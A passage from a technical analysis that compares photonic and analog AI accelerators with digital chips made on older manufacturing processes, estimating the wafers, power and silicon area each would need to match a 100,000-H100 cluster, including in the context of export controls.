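Even 4.1 seconds is very slow, since an H100 at peak throughput could do the same matrix multiplications in about 7 milliseconds. Faster links would help, but the simulated arrays are slow too. Energy use also grows with distance, because each hop to the next die takes 1.25 pJ per bit. Sending a bit across 20 dies takes 25 pJ, nearly twice as much as sending it over a pluggable optical link.

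Isobar's network model is fairly well tested. It reproduced to within 5.1% how latency grew with the distance between chips in Simba, a digital multi-chip processor.

*CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with fewer, more capable chips. Its simulated 7 nm design stores fixed weights in resistive memory, gives each layer its own cluster of chips and connects the chips with UCIe. Several requests pass through the layers at once, so the design doesn't need extra copies of the weights. The table shows its performance on Mistral-7B with prompts and answers of 4,096 tokens each.

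| | CHIPSMORE | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1,113 tokens/s at 31 W | 467 tokens/s at 350 W |
| Four requests | 3,004 tokens/s at 46 W | 1,666 tokens/s at 490 W |

Average traffic on the links between chips never exceeded 25% of their capacity, which is good evidence that traffic need not be a bottleneck for a small model in one package. But the comparison with an H100 is skewed in CHIPSMORE's favor, because four requests leave most of the H100's multipliers idle. The 7 nm process is also far more advanced than a mature node, and a model with 7 billion weights fits easily on a single GPU.

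In an April 2026 photonic study, Jahannia and colleagues tested 64 to 1,024 processing elements, each a 4×4 optical core, on three image classifiers and a Go-playing network. Increasing the number of elements eightfold, from 128 to 1,024, made the classifier GoogleNet only 4.8 times as fast. The share of time the elements spent on useful work fell from 85% to 52%. Idle time also wastes energy because the lasers stay on.

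The shape of the grid made a large difference. With 512 elements, the Go network took 49,300 cycles on a 16×32 grid and 306,000 on a 512×1 line, which also read weights from memory 18 times as often. The simulator assumes ideal links with a constant delay, so the diminishing returns it shows must come mainly from layers that fit the grid badly, although Jahannia and colleagues partly blame limited bandwidth between chips. Real links would add to the losses. The largest system holds only 16,384 weights, as many as one of Lightmatter's existing cores.

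### The case for many small chips

The best argument for analog memory is that fixed weights stay where they are stored. One layer of the example model has 3.2 billion weights, or 1.6 GB at 4 bits, which a GPU has to read from its memory for every batch. The activations passed from one layer to the next take 32.8 KB per token.

Optical links also suit a machine with thousands of chips, since it would fill many racks and copper links reach only about a metre. A photonics factory could make the links as well as the processors. *PICNIC* (2025), for example, proposes connecting in-memory computing chips with silicon photonics.

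Optical links help GPUs too. Madhavan and colleagues modelled 1,152 GPUs joined by optical links with four times the usual bandwidth, and found that prompts finished 2.2 to 2.9 times faster on current hardware. An optical processor also can't pass its light directly to the next chip, because its results have to go through electronics first.

### Training

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chips then send a second set of activation-sized data back across every pipeline boundary and perform four all-reduces per layer instead of two. The example with 10,000 chips would send about 3.2 GB per token. Because computation roughly triples, traffic is slightly lower relative to computation than in the forward pass alone.

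Copies of the model must also combine their gradients, the proposed changes to each weight, before every update. For a trillion weights at 16 bits, the gradients take up 2 terabytes, and each copy sends about twice that when the copies exchange them in a ring. If a copy is spread over 12,500 M1076s, each chip sends 320 MB, which takes about 8 milliseconds at 42 GB/s. Small chips aren't at a disadvantage here, because each holds fewer weights and so sends fewer gradients.

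Writing the updated weights is harder. A typical update is much smaller than one step of a 4-bit weight, so the system must keep a more precise copy of the weights in digital memory and repeatedly send new values to the arrays. Chong and colleagues use resistive memory only for fixed weights because writing to it takes a lot of energy and wears it out. They store small task-specific additions to the model in ordinary SRAM, which would allow some fine-tuning but not training from scratch.

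### Failures and synchronisation

All these simulations assume that every chip works and responds on time. Thürmer and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out failures and random delays and describe its times as a best case.

Delays and failures both become more common as the number of chips grows. An all-reduce waits for the slowest chip. If each chip is late once in 10,000 operations, an all-reduce over 100 chips is late 1% of the time, and one over 10,000 chips is late 63% of the time. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a group of seven GPUs has a failure about every nine months, while a group of 12,500 analog chips has one about every three and a half hours. During training, a failure can send the whole system back to its last saved state. During inference, the failed chip's part of the model is missing until a spare takes over, and the spare must either already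 hold the same weights or spend time programming them.

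## Comparison with digital chips made at mature nodes

A country limited to older factory lines can also use them to make ordinary digital accelerators. Photonic and analog chips themselves need digital electronics from such lines. PACE has a 28 nm control chip, and Lightmatter's processor has two 12 nm control chips. Photonic and analog hardware therefore helps the country get around its manufacturing limit only if it does better than digital chips from the same line.

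Lightmatter's processor has lower throughput than NVIDIA's T4, a 12 nm GPU from 2018. The T4 performs 130 TOPS at 8 bits with 13.6 billion transistors, while Lightmatter's package reaches half that throughput with 50 billion.

### Google's first TPU

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) was made on a 28 nm process a decade ago. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a 256×256 grid of 8-bit integer multipliers running at 700 MHz. By the density formula, this gives 65,536 × 2 × 700 million operations per second, or 92 TOPS. Google did not give an exact die area but said it was at most half that of a 662 mm² Intel processor, so the density is at least 92 ÷ 331, or 0.28 TOPS/mm².

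The TPU's compute density is about six times the 0.047 TOPS/mm² of Lightmatter's 2025 processor, and the gap would be wider if Lightmatter's figure included the control chips. The TPU's figure covers the whole die, including 28 MB of memory. Its multipliers take up about a quarter of the die, so on their own they reach about 1.1 TOPS/mm².

The TPU is also more efficient, delivering 1.2 TOPS/W at its 75 W rating compared with 0.84 for Lightmatter. It drew about 40 W while running an image network at 86 TOPS, or 2.2 TOPS/W, which is not far below the H100's 2.8. Lightmatter is more efficient only if one accepts its description of its operations as 16-bit, because the TPU runs at a quarter of its full speed on 16-bit numbers, which cuts it to 0.07 TOPS/mm² and at most 0.6 TOPS/W.

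However, most of Google's applications ran far below the 92 TOPS peak. The TPU averaged 21.4 TOPS across the six applications that made up nearly all of its neural network workload, because memory limited its throughput. To reach its peak, the chip had to perform about 1,350 MACs for every byte of weights it loaded, but the most heavily used application required only 200. Even at 21.4 TOPS, the TPU delivered 0.065 TOPS/mm², more than Lightmatter's peak.

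Google designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, and Jouppi and colleagues modelled improvements that would have been possible with more time. A 50% faster clock would have raised the peak density to about 0.42 TOPS/mm² but hardly sped up real applications. The faster memory already used in graphics cards would have made the applications 2.6 times as fast on average, not counting time spent on the host computer.

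The TPU also shows how much design matters at a fixed node. NVIDIA's K80, a 28 nm GPU with a much larger die, was about 15 times slower than the TPU on Google's mix of applications. One reason is that an 8-bit integer multiplier takes about a sixth the area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

### Newer digital chips

Transistors at 28 nm and on the common foundry versions of 22 nm are planar. At 14 nm and 12 nm, manufacturers use fin-shaped transistors, which leak less and pack more tightly but are harder to make. A good 14 nm chip is therefore weak evidence of what a planar production line can do.

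| Chip | Process | 8-bit TOPS | Die area | TOPS/mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, 2015 | 28 nm, planar | 92 | at most 331 mm² | at least 0.28 |
| NVIDIA T4, 2018 | 12 nm, fin | 130 | 545 mm² | 0.24 |
| Alibaba Hanguang 800, 2019 | 12 nm, fin | 825 | 709 mm² | 1.2 |
| Groq's first chip, 2020 | 14 nm, fin | 750 | 725 mm² | 1.0 |

The T4 is no denser than the TPU, despite its newer process, because it is a general-purpose GPU with graphics hardware. The two specialised chips are about four times as dense as the TPU and more than twice as dense as any finished analog chip in the earlier comparison. The H100 is only a little over twice as dense as the specialised chips.

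Groq's chip gets some of that density by leaving out external memory. Its 230 MB of on-chip memory holds about 460 million 4-bit weights, so a model with a trillion weights would take around 2,200 chips.

### Digital in-memory computing

Digital chips can also compute inside the memory, as analog memory chips do. In digital in-memory computing, a small logic gate next to each SRAM cell multiplies the stored bit by an input bit, and a tree of adders sums the results. The sum is digital and exact, so the chip needs no ADC and IR drop introduces no error.

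In 2021, TSMC reported a test array, made on a planar 22 nm process, that reached 16.3 TOPS/mm² and 89 TOPS/W with 4-bit numbers. An 8-bit multiplication takes four 4-bit ones, so the 8-bit equivalents would be about 4.1 TOPS/mm² and 22 TOPS/W. These figures cover only the core. If such arrays filled a quarter of a chip, as the TPU's multipliers do, the full-chip 8-bit density would be about 1 TOPS/mm².

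Axelera's Metis, a complete 12 nm chip of this kind, delivers 210 TOPS at 8 bits and 15 TOPS/W, according to the company. Its efficiency is about three times that of Mythic's M1076 and one and a half times that of IBM's phase-change chip in its fast mode. Much of the energy advantage credited to analog arrays seems to come from computing next to the memory, which digital circuits can also do.

Capacity is the weak point because SRAM cells are large. d-Matrix's *Corsair Product Brief* (2024) describes a card, built on a much newer process, with 2 GB of fast memory and up to 256 GB of slower memory. The card can read all of its fast memory in about 13 microseconds but would need 0.64 seconds for all of the slower memory. Holding a trillion 4-bit weights in fast memory would take 250 cards.

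### 14 nm logic on stacked DRAM

Stacking cheap memory directly on the logic addresses the problem that held back the TPU. In a November 2025 speech, Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and senior figure in China's chip industry association, proposed bonding 14 nm logic to 18 nm DRAM, the main memory used in most computers. According to Geopolitechs' translation, *Top Chinese chip expert*, Wei claimed performance comparable to NVIDIA's 4 nm chips, with 85% less energy and 57% of the cost of conventional designs. Wei didn't identify the chips behind that comparison.

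Reporters were sceptical at the time. In *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*, Tom's Hardware called the design hypothetical and saw no evidence that it existed. In *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*, it put the claimed throughput at 120 trillion operations per second, about an eighth of an H100's 16-bit throughput.

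Eight months later, in July 2026, Wei's Shanghai startup, Dongfang Suanxin, unveiled the DF1000. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) lists its throughput as 520 TOPS in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in training, and its memory bandwidth as 6.4 terabytes per second. The H100 has a throughput of 989 TOPS in the same format and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. By the company's own specifications, the DF1000 therefore has about half the H100's computing power and nearly twice its memory bandwidth.

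That balance suits answer generation. Each token takes two operations per weight, and a BF16 weight takes two bytes, so every byte loaded supports one operation per token in the batch. Counting only weight traffic, and assuming the model fits in memory, the DF1000 reaches its peak compute rate at about 81 tokens per batch and the H100 at about 295. Below 81 tokens, the DF1000 would be 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The two would be equally fast at about 155 tokens, and in large batches the DF1000 would run at about half the H100's speed.

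The DF1000's published specifications don't include die area or power, so outsiders can't calculate its density. A single die could be at most 858 mm², so if the DF1000 has only one, its density is at least 0.6 TOPS/mm² in BF16. NVIDIA's V100, a 12 nm GPU, reached only about 0.15 TOPS/mm² in a similar format. A fourfold improvement at 14 nm is possible, but it seems more likely that the DF1000 contains several logic dies.

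*China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes the stacking as hybrid bonding of whole wafers. This lowers yield because a good die can be bonded to a bad one. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 81% of two-layer chips and 59% of five-layer chips will work, before counting bonding faults. TrendForce reports that Wei concedes the yield problem and regards limited access to advanced nodes as the ultimate limit on performance.

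Ordinary DRAM matters here because the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used beside GPUs is hard for China to get. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company made HBM in volume as of late November 2026.

The DF1000 has moved beyond the laboratory but is not yet a proven product. The company promised shipments by the end of 2026, and 网易's *7天适配大模型、年底千卡级集群交付* (2026) reported in October that it planned to deliver a cluster of about a thousand cards by then. Such a cluster would have the BF16 throughput of roughly 530 H100s, or half a per cent of the reference cluster. The successor may come later than advertised. TrendForce reports a launch in the last quarter of 2026, but China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) quotes Wei as expecting only to finish the design by the end of the year.

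A second Shanghai company, Guangyu Xinchen, says its own 3D-stacked processors have gone into mass production (Hsiao 2026, DIGITIMES). They are for edge devices such as cameras and robots rather than data centres.

### Precision, software and yield

Digital chips produce the same output for the same input every time, and their memory can correct its own errors. Google required every server in the TPU comparison to have memory that corrects single-bit errors. Natalino and colleagues point out that analog and photonic devices have no built-in error detection or correction, which matters more as the number of chips grows.

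Analog devices have also been found to lack a clear programming procedure. An engineer can calculate the settings from a computer model of the hardware, but the model never quite matches the real chip. Tuning the chip directly is more accurate, but it requires lengthy calibration and scales badly to large networks. A GPU, by contrast, can switch to a different AI model in a few seconds.

The TPU has about a dozen instructions, and its driver compiled a network automatically the first time the network ran. Google's six applications were only 100 to 1,500 lines of code each, because programmers wrote them in a standard framework. Makers of new digital chips still have to develop the supporting software. Dongfang Suanxin had to write its own compiler, communication library and training framework, according to 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026). But an analog chip needs calibration in addition to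 all of that software.

Digital chips also have the advantage in yield, unless they are stacked. Designers can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest of the chip. In an MZI mesh, small fabrication errors accumulate along the light's path. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues consider this the main limit on such meshes and note that the known corrections reduce efficiency.

### Which workloads suit which chips

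Digital chips have their clearest advantage in training. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on V100 GPUs made at 12 nm, and nobody has trained a model of that size on photonic or analog hardware. The advantage is less clear for digital chips made on a planar production line, since the first TPU could only run trained networks, but researchers did train networks on 28 nm GPUs. Digital chips are also better for serving large models in big batches, where peak density matters most and each load of weights serves many users.

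Analog flash does best with small networks that rarely change and must run on little power. The M1076 holds 80 million weights, enough for five of Google's six applications. On the most heavily used one, the TPU delivered 12.3 TOPS and must have drawn between 28 W, its idle power, and 40 W. That is 0.3 to 0.4 TOPS/W, compared with the M1076's rated 5.2. The real gap would be smaller, because the M1076 wouldn't reach its peak either and the TPU had slow memory. But the M1076 uses an older process and keeps its weights without power.

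The storage argument for flat analog arrays is weaker than their supporters suggest. IBM's phase-change chip holds about 29,000 weights per square millimetre, while the TPU's on-chip memory alone has room for about 89,000 8-bit weights per square millimetre of die. The TPU also had 8 GB of external DRAM for large models. Using that DRAM, about 117 TPUs could hold a trillion 8-bit weights, compared with 12,500 M1076s, although each pass through the weights would take a quarter of a second. Only the 3D NAND design, at about 5 million weights per square millimetre, has a clear lead in storage, and it needs a 3D NAND production line as well as a logic line.

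Photonics could in theory compete on throughput. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put upper limits on what future designs might achieve:

| Design | Density | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Microring weight banks | 0.5 TOPS/mm² | 15 TOPS/W |
| Photonic crossbars | 2 TOPS/mm² | 0.4 TOPS/W |
| MZI meshes | 10 TOPS/mm² | 10 TOPS/W |

Rings would be less than twice as dense as the TPU, and crossbars would use at least three times as much energy. Meshes would be denser than every digital chip in this section, but that estimate assumes ideal passive components and allows matrices of up to 800×800. The link budgets discussed earlier allow only a few dozen rows.

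The remaining advantage of optics is speed, though it is smaller than the headline numbers imply. In the TPU, a sum over 256 rows takes at least 256 cycles, or 0.37 microseconds, while PACE completes a step in 3 nanoseconds. But Google built the TPU for throughput. A digital chip with a tree of adders could sum 64 products in six steps plus one for the multiplication, which takes 10 nanoseconds at 700 MHz. For a matrix the size of PACE's, optics would then be about three times as fast. That difference would not matter for a chatbot. Google's developers wanted answers within 7 milliseconds, which is more than two million times as long as one PACE step.

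Optical devices can also run faster than electronic clocks. In a 2022 review, Zhou and colleagues put the usual limit for those clocks at several gigahertz, while the modulators in *120 GOPS Photonic Tensor Core in Thin-film Lithium Niobate* can change a weight 60 billion times per second. That core still performs less than 1/700 as many operations per second as the TPU, because it performs one MAC at a time. A digital chip can also handle a fast signal by splitting it into parallel streams. At 700 MHz, 29 streams would keep up with 20 billion samples per second, though splitting the signal takes more area and adds some delay.

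Optics is therefore best suited to signals that arrive very fast and need an immediate response. Liu and colleagues suggest wideband microwave signals and real-time image processing in autonomous systems, and MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* mentions lidar and high-speed telecommunications. Some of these signals are already light, so a photonic chip could process them without converting them first.

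## Silicon area, wafers and power to match a GPU cluster

The reference cluster of 100,000 H100s delivers 198 million TOPS at 8 bits from 81.4 m² of silicon, and its GPUs draw 70 MW. Dividing this throughput by that of a single photonic or analog chip gives the number of chips needed to match it, which ranges from about 200,000, on the most favourable photonic figures, to more than 12 million.

### From throughput to wafers

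Matching the GPU cluster at 1 TOPS/mm² would take 198 m² of silicon, and the area scales inversely with compute density. The silicon crossbar built by Kovaios and colleagues reaches 0.48 TOPS/mm², counting only the core, so it would need 412 m².

Factories process silicon on round wafers, usually 300 mm across, and the rectangular dies along the rim come out incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

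dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies. For the H100's 814 mm² die, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 dies per wafer, so 100,000 GPUs take about 1,600 wafers.

The table assumes that every complete die works and every chip runs at its peak. It also counts all operations equally, regardless of accuracy, and leaves out servers, external memory and cooling. The first assumption favors the H100, because its large die is the most likely to contain a defect, but the other simplifications mostly favor the chips it is compared with.

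| Cluster built from | Chips | Silicon area | 300 mm wafers | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, 4 nm | 100,000 | 81 m² | 1,600 | 70 MW |
| Lightmatter's processor, photonic dies only | 3.0 million packages | 4,200 m² | 73,000 | 236 MW |
| Google's first TPU, 28 nm | 2.2 million | at most 710 m² | 12,000 | 161 MW |
| Homodyne processor, optical grid only | 200,000 | 83 m² | 1,500 | 0.6 to 141 MW |
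| IBM 64-core chip, 14 nm, precise mode | 12.3 million | 1,800 m² | 28,000 | 80 MW |
| Mythic M1076, 40 nm | 11.9 million | 2,300 m² | 37,000 | 38 MW |

### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter reports 65.5 TOPS and 78 W for a package with four photonic dies of 349 mm² each. Matching the cluster would take 3.02 million packages containing 12.1 million photonic dies. At 166 dies per wafer, those dies would take 73,000 wafers, 46 times as many as for the H100s.

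The control chips look like a bigger obstacle than the photonics. With 50 billion transistors per package, the photonic cluster would have 19 times as many transistors as the GPU cluster it replaces. If most of them are on the 12 nm control chips, those chips would cover at least 510 mm² per package, and the cluster would need roughly 26,000 wafers of 12 nm logic. Alibaba's Hanguang 800, a purely digital 12 nm chip, could match the H100s with about 3,200 wafers, about an eighth as many.

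### A 28 nm digital chip

Google's first TPU reaches 92 TOPS at a rated 75 W on a die of at most 331 mm². Matching the cluster would take 2.15 million TPUs, which would fill 12,200 wafers at 176 dies per wafer and draw 161 MW at rated power. This is nearly eight times the wafers and 2.3 times the power of the H100s. The TPUs would need a sixth as many wafers as Lightmatter's photonic dies, all made in a planar process, and no additional control chips.

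The 75 W is a thermal rating. The TPU drew roughly 40 W while running the network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo at 86 TOPS. At that power, the cluster's chips would draw 92 MW.

### The homodyne processor

Zhou and colleagues report 1,000 TOPS at 20 Gbaud from an optical grid of about 419 mm². At that rate, matching the cluster would take 198,000 grids, or 83 m² of silicon from about 1,500 wafers. This is almost exactly what the GPUs need, and an older production line could make the grids.

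The count does not include the modulators. Each grid needs 356 of them, one for each of its 256 rows and 100 columns. At 1.5 mm² each, they would add 106 m² of lithium niobate across the cluster, more than the total area of the grids. Thin-film lithium niobate commonly comes on 150 mm wafers, and the cluster would need about 11,000 of them.

The chip count could turn out higher, since the largest parallel test drove only 8×8 units. But the real disagreement is over power:

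| Basis | TOPS/W | Cluster power |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' estimate | 330 | 0.6 MW |
| The same grid with fast receivers | 9 | 22 MW |
| Independent model, 4 bits | 1.4 | 141 MW |
| Independent model, 4 bits, separate chips | 0.89 | 222 MW |
| Independent model, 6 bits | 0.24 | 825 MW |
| Independent model, 8 bits | 0.025 | 7,900 MW |

The 0.6 MW figure looks too low. At 1 pJ per converted value, the digital-to-analog converters for 356 inputs would draw 7 W per grid, or 1.4 MW in all, before counting the lasers and receivers. But even if the true power were ten times the 0.6 MW figure, the homodyne cluster would draw far less than the GPUs' 70 MW.

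The model in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* is probably too pessimistic about homodyne detection, because it covers a related design that dims one beam twice. But it leaves out memory, host computers and cooling, which biases its estimates the other way. Its figure of 0.89 TOPS/W is for modulators and passive optics on separate chips, as in Zhou and colleagues' system. This separation adds 6.5 dB of coupling loss. Only very small designs, with three wavelengths, reached 8 bits.

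Comparing a 4-bit photonic cluster with 8-bit GPUs also favors the photonic cluster. If each 8-bit multiplication takes four 4-bit ones, the photonic cluster's 141 MW becomes about 565 MW. If 4 bits are enough, the cluster should be compared with GPUs working at 4 bits. About 14,700 NVIDIA B300s would supply 198 million TOPS in that format for 16 MW, and only the first row of the table is below that power.

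### Analog memory

Matching the H100s would take 3.1 million of IBM's chips, 7,200 wafers and 20 MW in the fast read mode, or 12.3 million chips, 28,000 wafers and 80 MW in the precise mode. The precise mode is the fairer basis for now. The fast mode needs a correction because phase-change cells respond differently to positive and negative read voltages, and *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* leaves that correction to future work.

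Mythic's 40 nm flash chip is the only analog chip in the table made on a mature node. It would need three times as many wafers as the TPU but only a quarter of the power. That trade-off might suit a country with plenty of old factory capacity and little electricity, although China's situation is closer to the reverse.

Storage is no longer the constraint at this scale. The 11.9 million flash chips would hold 950 trillion weights, or about 340 copies of Kimi K3. The 12.3 million IBM chips would hold 18 copies. The owner would need most of those copies to keep the arrays in use.

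### Yield and utilisation

Real wafers have defects. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies with none is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a reasonable figure for a well-run line, 72% of TPU dies and 70% of Lightmatter's photonic dies would be free of defects, but only 44% of H100 dies. Yield therefore narrows the gap a little, though by less than the formula implies, because NVIDIA sells H100s with some processing blocks switched off and can therefore use many dies that have defects.

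Analog arrays can also tolerate some faulty cells. On one IBM chip, more than 99% of the cells could be programmed properly in 63 of the 64 cores, and 98.4% in the worst core. One per cent of a core is still 655 weights, and the rest of the network has to compensate for them.

If the manufacturer packaged Lightmatter's four photonic dies without testing them first, only about a quarter of the packages would have four good dies. It would have to test every die before packaging, and testing optics on a wafer is slower than testing logic.

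Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a chip delivers on real work. H100s typically reach around 40% in large training runs, while Google's TPU averaged 23%. No comparable figure exists for Lightmatter's processor on large models, so the sensitivity table uses the TPU's. This raises the number of chips needed to about 1.7 times what it would be at the H100's utilisation.

| Assumption | Lightmatter wafers (photonic) | TPU wafers |
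|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 defects per cm² | 103,000 | 17,000 |
| 23% utilisation, against 40% for the GPUs | 125,000 | 21,000 |
| Both of these | 178,000 | 29,000 |
| Match the H100s' 16-bit throughput instead | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| Clock 50% faster | 49,000 | 8,100 |
| Clock ten times faster | 7,300 | not feasible |

The 16-bit row is based on Lightmatter's number format as claimed and on the TPU running at a quarter of its 8-bit speed. This comparison favours photonics the most, but the TPU still needs fewer wafers. The photonic processor would need fewer if its clock were ten times faster and its converters and control chips could match that speed without getting larger. The last row is an estimate for a processor that nobody has built.

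### Servers, memory and cooling

Lightmatter's servers hold up to eight photonic processors and two Intel Xeon host processors, so the cluster would fill 378,000 servers in 47,000 racks. If each Xeon draws 250 W, the Xeons would add 189 MW. The lasers might add another 48 MW if the 78 W per package doesn't already include them.

Jouppi and colleagues list a rated power of 861 W for a server with four TPUs, but the TPUs account for only 300 W of that. NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server is rated at about 10.2 kW. These ratings exclude cooling. To account for it, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses a default multiplier of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

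| Cluster | Chips | With servers | With cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 70 MW | 128 MW | 153–179 MW |
| Lightmatter | 236 MW | 425 MW | 510–595 MW |
| TPU | 161 MW | 463 MW | 556–648 MW |

The TPU does worst in this comparison, mainly because Google put so few in each server. With 16 TPUs sharing one host, the middle figure would fall to about 240 MW. Rated power also overstates actual consumption. The four-TPU server drew 384 W when busy, which would put the cluster at 206 MW.

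Memory bandwidth is harder to fix by rearranging servers. Each TPU reads its weights at 34 GB/s, so 2.15 million of them would total 73 petabytes per second, compared with 335 for the H100s. The TPU cluster would therefore generate answers in small batches at about a fifth of the speed expected from its TOPS. With the graphics memory from NVIDIA's K80, which dates from the same period and supplied 160 GB/s per die, the TPUs would reach 344 petabytes per second and match the H100s. This would take 2.15 million sets of ordinary graphics memory, but none of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the H100 uses.

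### Why training is harder to match

All these estimates suit inference better than training. Inference takes one matrix multiplication per layer, of weights by inputs. Training adds two more of the same size. One multiplies the errors by the transposed weights to pass the errors back to earlier layers. The other multiplies the errors by the inputs to calculate how each weight should change.

An array that stores weights is of little use for multiplying errors by inputs, because it stores neither. That multiplication is a third of the total work and would go to digital chips, so an analog cluster that matched the reference cluster in training would still need the digital equivalent of 33,000 H100s, or about 700,000 TPUs. Passing errors back through the weights is also awkward. IBM's chip has converters for reading its arrays in only one direction, so it would need a second, transposed copy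 of every matrix.

Training also needs more precision than inference. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that 8-bit integers were usually good enough for inference, while virtually all training used floating point. A 16-bit floating-point adder can take 38 times the area and 13 times the energy of an 8-bit integer adder. Developers have since trained large models partly in 8-bit floating point, so training needs less precision than it did. But analog results accurate to 3 or 4 bits still fall well short of what it needs, and Lightmatter itself says that the energy used by photonic computation rises exponentially with precision, or faster.

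To write new weights, IBM's controller programs 256 devices at a time, one in each row and column, and repeats a cycle of pulses and readings until each device is close enough to its target. With four devices per weight, an array has 1,024 such groups. If each group needed ten one-microsecond cycles, rewriting an array would take about 10 milliseconds, and all the arrays could be rewritten at the same time. A training step on a large cluster usually takes several seconds, so rewriting would be fast enough for a machine that holds the whole model.

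Wear could be a problem for training. Training on 15 trillion tokens with 15 million tokens per update takes a million updates. At ten pulses per update, every cell would receive 10 million pulses. Optical phase-change cells last for 1 million to 100 million writes, so a single run could wear them out. Flash usually survives no more than about 100,000 erasures, which rules out the flash-based M1076. A controller could accumulate small changes in digital memory and rewrite a cell only when its weight has moved by a full step. This would avoid most of the writes, but the arrays would then compute with slightly stale weights.

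Designs that send weights through fast modulators avoid both problems. The lithium niobate core in *120 GOPS Photonic Tensor Core in Thin-film Lithium Niobate* updates its weight at 60 GHz. Its designers use this for in-situ training, in which the processor's actual outputs guide each update, so the network learns to compensate for flaws in the hardware and changes in its surroundings. But matching the reference cluster would take 1.6 billion of these cores. The homodyne grid uses the same principle at a far larger scale, and its inputs can be weights, errors or activations. That makes it the most plausible photonic candidate for training. Zhou and colleagues name large-scale training as a goal, although the language model they ran was already trained.

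Failures would also interrupt training more often. At one failure per chip every five years, the H100 cluster would lose a GPU every 26 minutes, the TPU cluster a chip every 73 seconds and the Lightmatter cluster a package every 52 seconds.

### The largest clusters of 2026

A cluster of 100,000 H100s was the largest in the world in September 2024. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with computing power equivalent to 1.475 million H100s and 1,246 MW for its computing hardware. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is second, with the equivalent of just over a million H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle site, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta each have around 800,000 H100 equivalents.

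Matching Colossus 2 would take 14.75 times the reference cluster:

| Built from | 300 mm wafers | Chip power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 23,000 | 1.0 GW |
| Lightmatter (photonic dies only) | 1.07 million | 3.5 GW |
| 28 nm TPU | 180,000 | 2.4 GW |
| Homodyne processor (optical grid only) | 21,000 | 9 MW to 2.1 GW |
| IBM 64-core chip, precise mode | 417,000 | 1.2 GW |

For comparison, the 99 sites that Epoch tracks total 15.7 GW. Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and this error is small compared with the differences in the table.

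The target also moves. If the trend held, the record would be about 11 times higher by the time a country finished a two-year build. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s within two years. Such plans sometimes slip or shrink. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the planned size of a Cedar Rapids site from the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s to 2.3 million.

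### A real cluster without NVIDIA's best chips

A digital cluster close to the reference cluster already exists in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the 8-bit throughput of 81,000 H100s, 170 MW of power for computing hardware, and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Most of its chips, about 105,000, are Huawei Ascend 910Cs. Scaled up to match the reference cluster, the site would need 210 MW, about 1.6 times what H100 servers need and half of Lightmatter's figure. The exact throughput is uncertain, as Epoch lowered its estimate from 89,000 H100 equivalents in November.

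The 910C site is the standard that a photonic or analog cluster would have to beat, because a country that can make Ascend chips has little reason to build 3 million photonic packages instead. The site doesn't show what a mature node can do, because the 910C is made on a 7 nm-class process.

Published estimates of matching NVIDIA by using more chips also concern Huawei's digital chips. In the baseline scenario of SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, making millions of Ascend dies takes at most 20,000 wafers a month. The Horinger site used only about 217,000 dies, at two per 910C. By this account, the supply of logic wafers does not limit Huawei.

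Others are much less optimistic about finished chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of NVIDIA's. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and NVIDIA gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does. Together, these figures imply that Huawei's output is around half a per cent of NVIDIA's, which is consistent with the Council's claim.

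The estimates are compatible if memory is the bottleneck, in which case wafer counts alone are a poor guide to what a country can build. An older digital design with ordinary graphics memory would at least avoid HBM, but would need millions more chips. Photonic processors would still need memory to supply a large model's weights, so computing with light doesn't avoid the problem.

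## Factory capacity, export rules and bypass in practice

Matching the reference cluster would take about 12,000 wafers of 28 nm TPUs, 37,000 of Mythic's flash chips or 73,000 of Lightmatter's photonic dies. Older factories process far more wafers than that every month, but few of them can make photonic chips.

### Wafer supply

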